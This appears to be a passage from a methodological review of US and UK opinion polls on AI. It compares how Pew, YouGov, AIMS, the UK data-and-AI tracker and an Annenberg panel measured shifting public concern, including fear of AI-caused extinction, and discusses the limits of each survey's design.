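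The analyst would match respondents in the December 2022 and summer 2023 files and count how many moved between each pair of answers. Linking a third wave would help separate lasting changes from noise. Linking responses from 2023 and 2026 would show whether the young adults who are worried now are the same people who were calmer in 2023.

Pew supplies most of its weights for single waves and warns against relying on them when combining several. People who answer twice may differ from those who answer once, so an analyst who links their answers across waves would need to build new weights. Pew also removes some people from the panel. It stops inviting anyone who skips the annual profile survey, and it occasionally retires members of over-represented groups, such as highly educated people.

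The number of people who answered both surveys depends on which two are compared. The summer 2023 survey had about as many respondents as the whole panel has members today, so most people who were on the panel then and answered a later survey should have answered this one too. The June 2025 survey had 5,023 respondents. If Pew had drawn the 2025 and 2026 samples at random from the same 10,000 members, about 1,750 people would have answered both. The real number is probably lower, because some members left and others joined in between.

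No published study appears to have linked the waves to measure how individual members' answers to this question changed. Until someone does, Pew's results support the claim that many panel members became more concerned in 2023, but we can't estimate how many from them.

### YouGov's questions about extinction

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. The table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned. The figure for late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing website that reported YouGov's results.

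| | Concerned | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023, first poll | 46% | 20,810 |
| April 2023, second poll | 46% | 1,000 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | – |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that concern about AI's risks appears to have risen in the few public surveys that repeated their questions. But in YouGov's polls, concern about extinction fell between April 2023 and late 2024, by more than chance would easily explain. Pew's measure of general concern hardly changed between the summers of 2023 and 2024. People may have become less afraid of extinction while remaining worried about AI in daily life, but the two organisations also asked different people.

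The April 2023 polls followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause in some AI development. The first poll mentioned the fears raised in the letter just before asking about extinction, which might have raised the result. The second moved that question to the end, asked about eight other threats as well, and let people answer that AI couldn't possibly end humanity. Concern was still 46%. The order of the questions probably didn't cause the high figure, although the effects of several changes made at once could have cancelled each other out. Publicity about the letter may have alarmed people for a while or changed who answered.

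The six-point rise between March and June 2025 is only slightly larger than the margin of error for the difference between two samples of about 1,100 people. Responses to another YouGov question are clearer evidence that its respondents became gloomier. The share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. It was 45% in August 2025, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and 46% in April 2026.

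But over much the same period, workers seemed to become less worried about jobs in their own industry. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of those jobs fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% in April 2026. So large a swing away from the general trend is a reason to suspect the samples or the questions that came before this one, though workers could have changed their minds twice.

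YouGov selects new respondents for each poll, though some panel members may have answered the extinction question more than once. The firm keeps members' earlier answers, since it weights its polls by the party people named in the past. It could therefore look for individuals who changed their minds, but its published tables give only overall and group results.

YouGov asks people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023 (YouGov, *There has been a 10pt increase*, 2023). In 2023, people were no more likely than the year before to think that humanity would die out in their lifetime, so AI may have moved up their list without making extinction seem more likely. YouGov put the same question to 1,128 Americans in August 2025, and 16% chose AI (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025),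 but an American sample can't show whether British opinion had settled.

More recent polls of Americans don't extend the original series either. In the 2026 YouGov poll that found 41% concerned about the end of the human race, the question was about "a technology", not AI. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. That is about half the share in YouGov's October 2025 poll, but YouGov worded its question differently and asked all adults, not only registered voters.

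### New samples in the United States and Britain

The AIMS survey recruits a new sample for each wave. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) describe the early waves, which had 1,232 respondents in 2021, 1,169 in the main 2023 survey and 1,099 in a supplementary 2023 survey. The Sentience Institute reported that Americans were significantly more concerned about AI in 2023 than in 2021, and more of them expected it to cause harm. Pew's results show a change in the same direction, which is useful because the two surveys recruit separately.

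The Sentience Institute said the methods in the two years were identical apart from one small wording change, but it still advised caution about a trend based on two waves. With samples of this size, the share giving a particular answer must move by about four percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The survey also has no repeat respondents whose answers could be compared between years.

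The UK government's tracker of attitudes to data and AI has larger samples but the same limitation. The polling firm Savanta interviewed 4,320 adults online in June and July 2022 and 4,225 in August 2023 for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). It weighted each wave by gender, age, region, social grade and ethnicity to match the UK population that year. The weights do not correct for selective response within each group.

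In the 2023 wave, 14% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, 25% expected a negative one and 58% were neutral, according to UKAuthority. The 2024 wave had more than 5,000 respondents, and the government concluded from it that concerns dominated public perceptions of AI (Trendall, 2024, *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*). That conclusion describes a single year, so it doesn't show a trend. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI, Wave 4* reports growing trust and optimism about how organisations use data, which readers could easily mistake for a change of opinion about AI.

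The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran another survey from November 2025 to March 2026. DSIT asked people to respond online and offered a paper form to those who couldn't or didn't want to. This was the survey's first year, so it can't yet show a trend, and it is a poor continuation of the tracker because the two use different methods. DSIT similarly warns about comparing it with an older government survey on digital skills.

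### A panel that asked the same people twice

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a random-sample panel about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The first wave had 1,330 respondents and the second had 1,320. Of the first group, 1,241 people (93%) answered both. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the full samples and also gives the average change among people who answered twice, which is the kind of result that Pew's linked files could provide.

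| | First wave | Second wave | Change between full samples | Change among the same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) | +12.5 (9.0 to 16.1) |
| Think government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to 7.1) |
| Expect AI to have a negative impact on the US | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.3) |

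The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. They are narrower when the same people answer both times because comparing each person with their own earlier answer removes much of the chance variation between samples. Two separate samples would need to be almost twice as large to match that precision.

Opposition to data centres clearly grew among people who answered both times, so new respondents can't explain the rise. But respondents who answer only once can affect a total. Negative expectations about AI's impact on the country fell by 2.4 points between the full samples, but by only 1.4 points among people who answered both times. The other point comes from the 89 people who left, the 79 who joined, and any difference in weighting. Neither fall is large enough to rule out chance.

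Individuals' answers also changed much more than the averages did. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64. If the correlation was the same when answers were grouped as negative or not negative, about 17% of people switched groups in four months. Some of that switching is probably noise.

Annenberg didn't ask about human extinction. LEAP's repeated question to the public wasn't about catastrophe, and that panel began only in 2025. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that little research has examined how audiences revise their beliefs about existential risk from AI. No academic panel appears to have asked the same members of the public about an AI catastrophe before and after ChatGPT's release, or in both 2023 and 2026. Pew's linked files could cover both periods, but only for general concern about AI in daily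 life.
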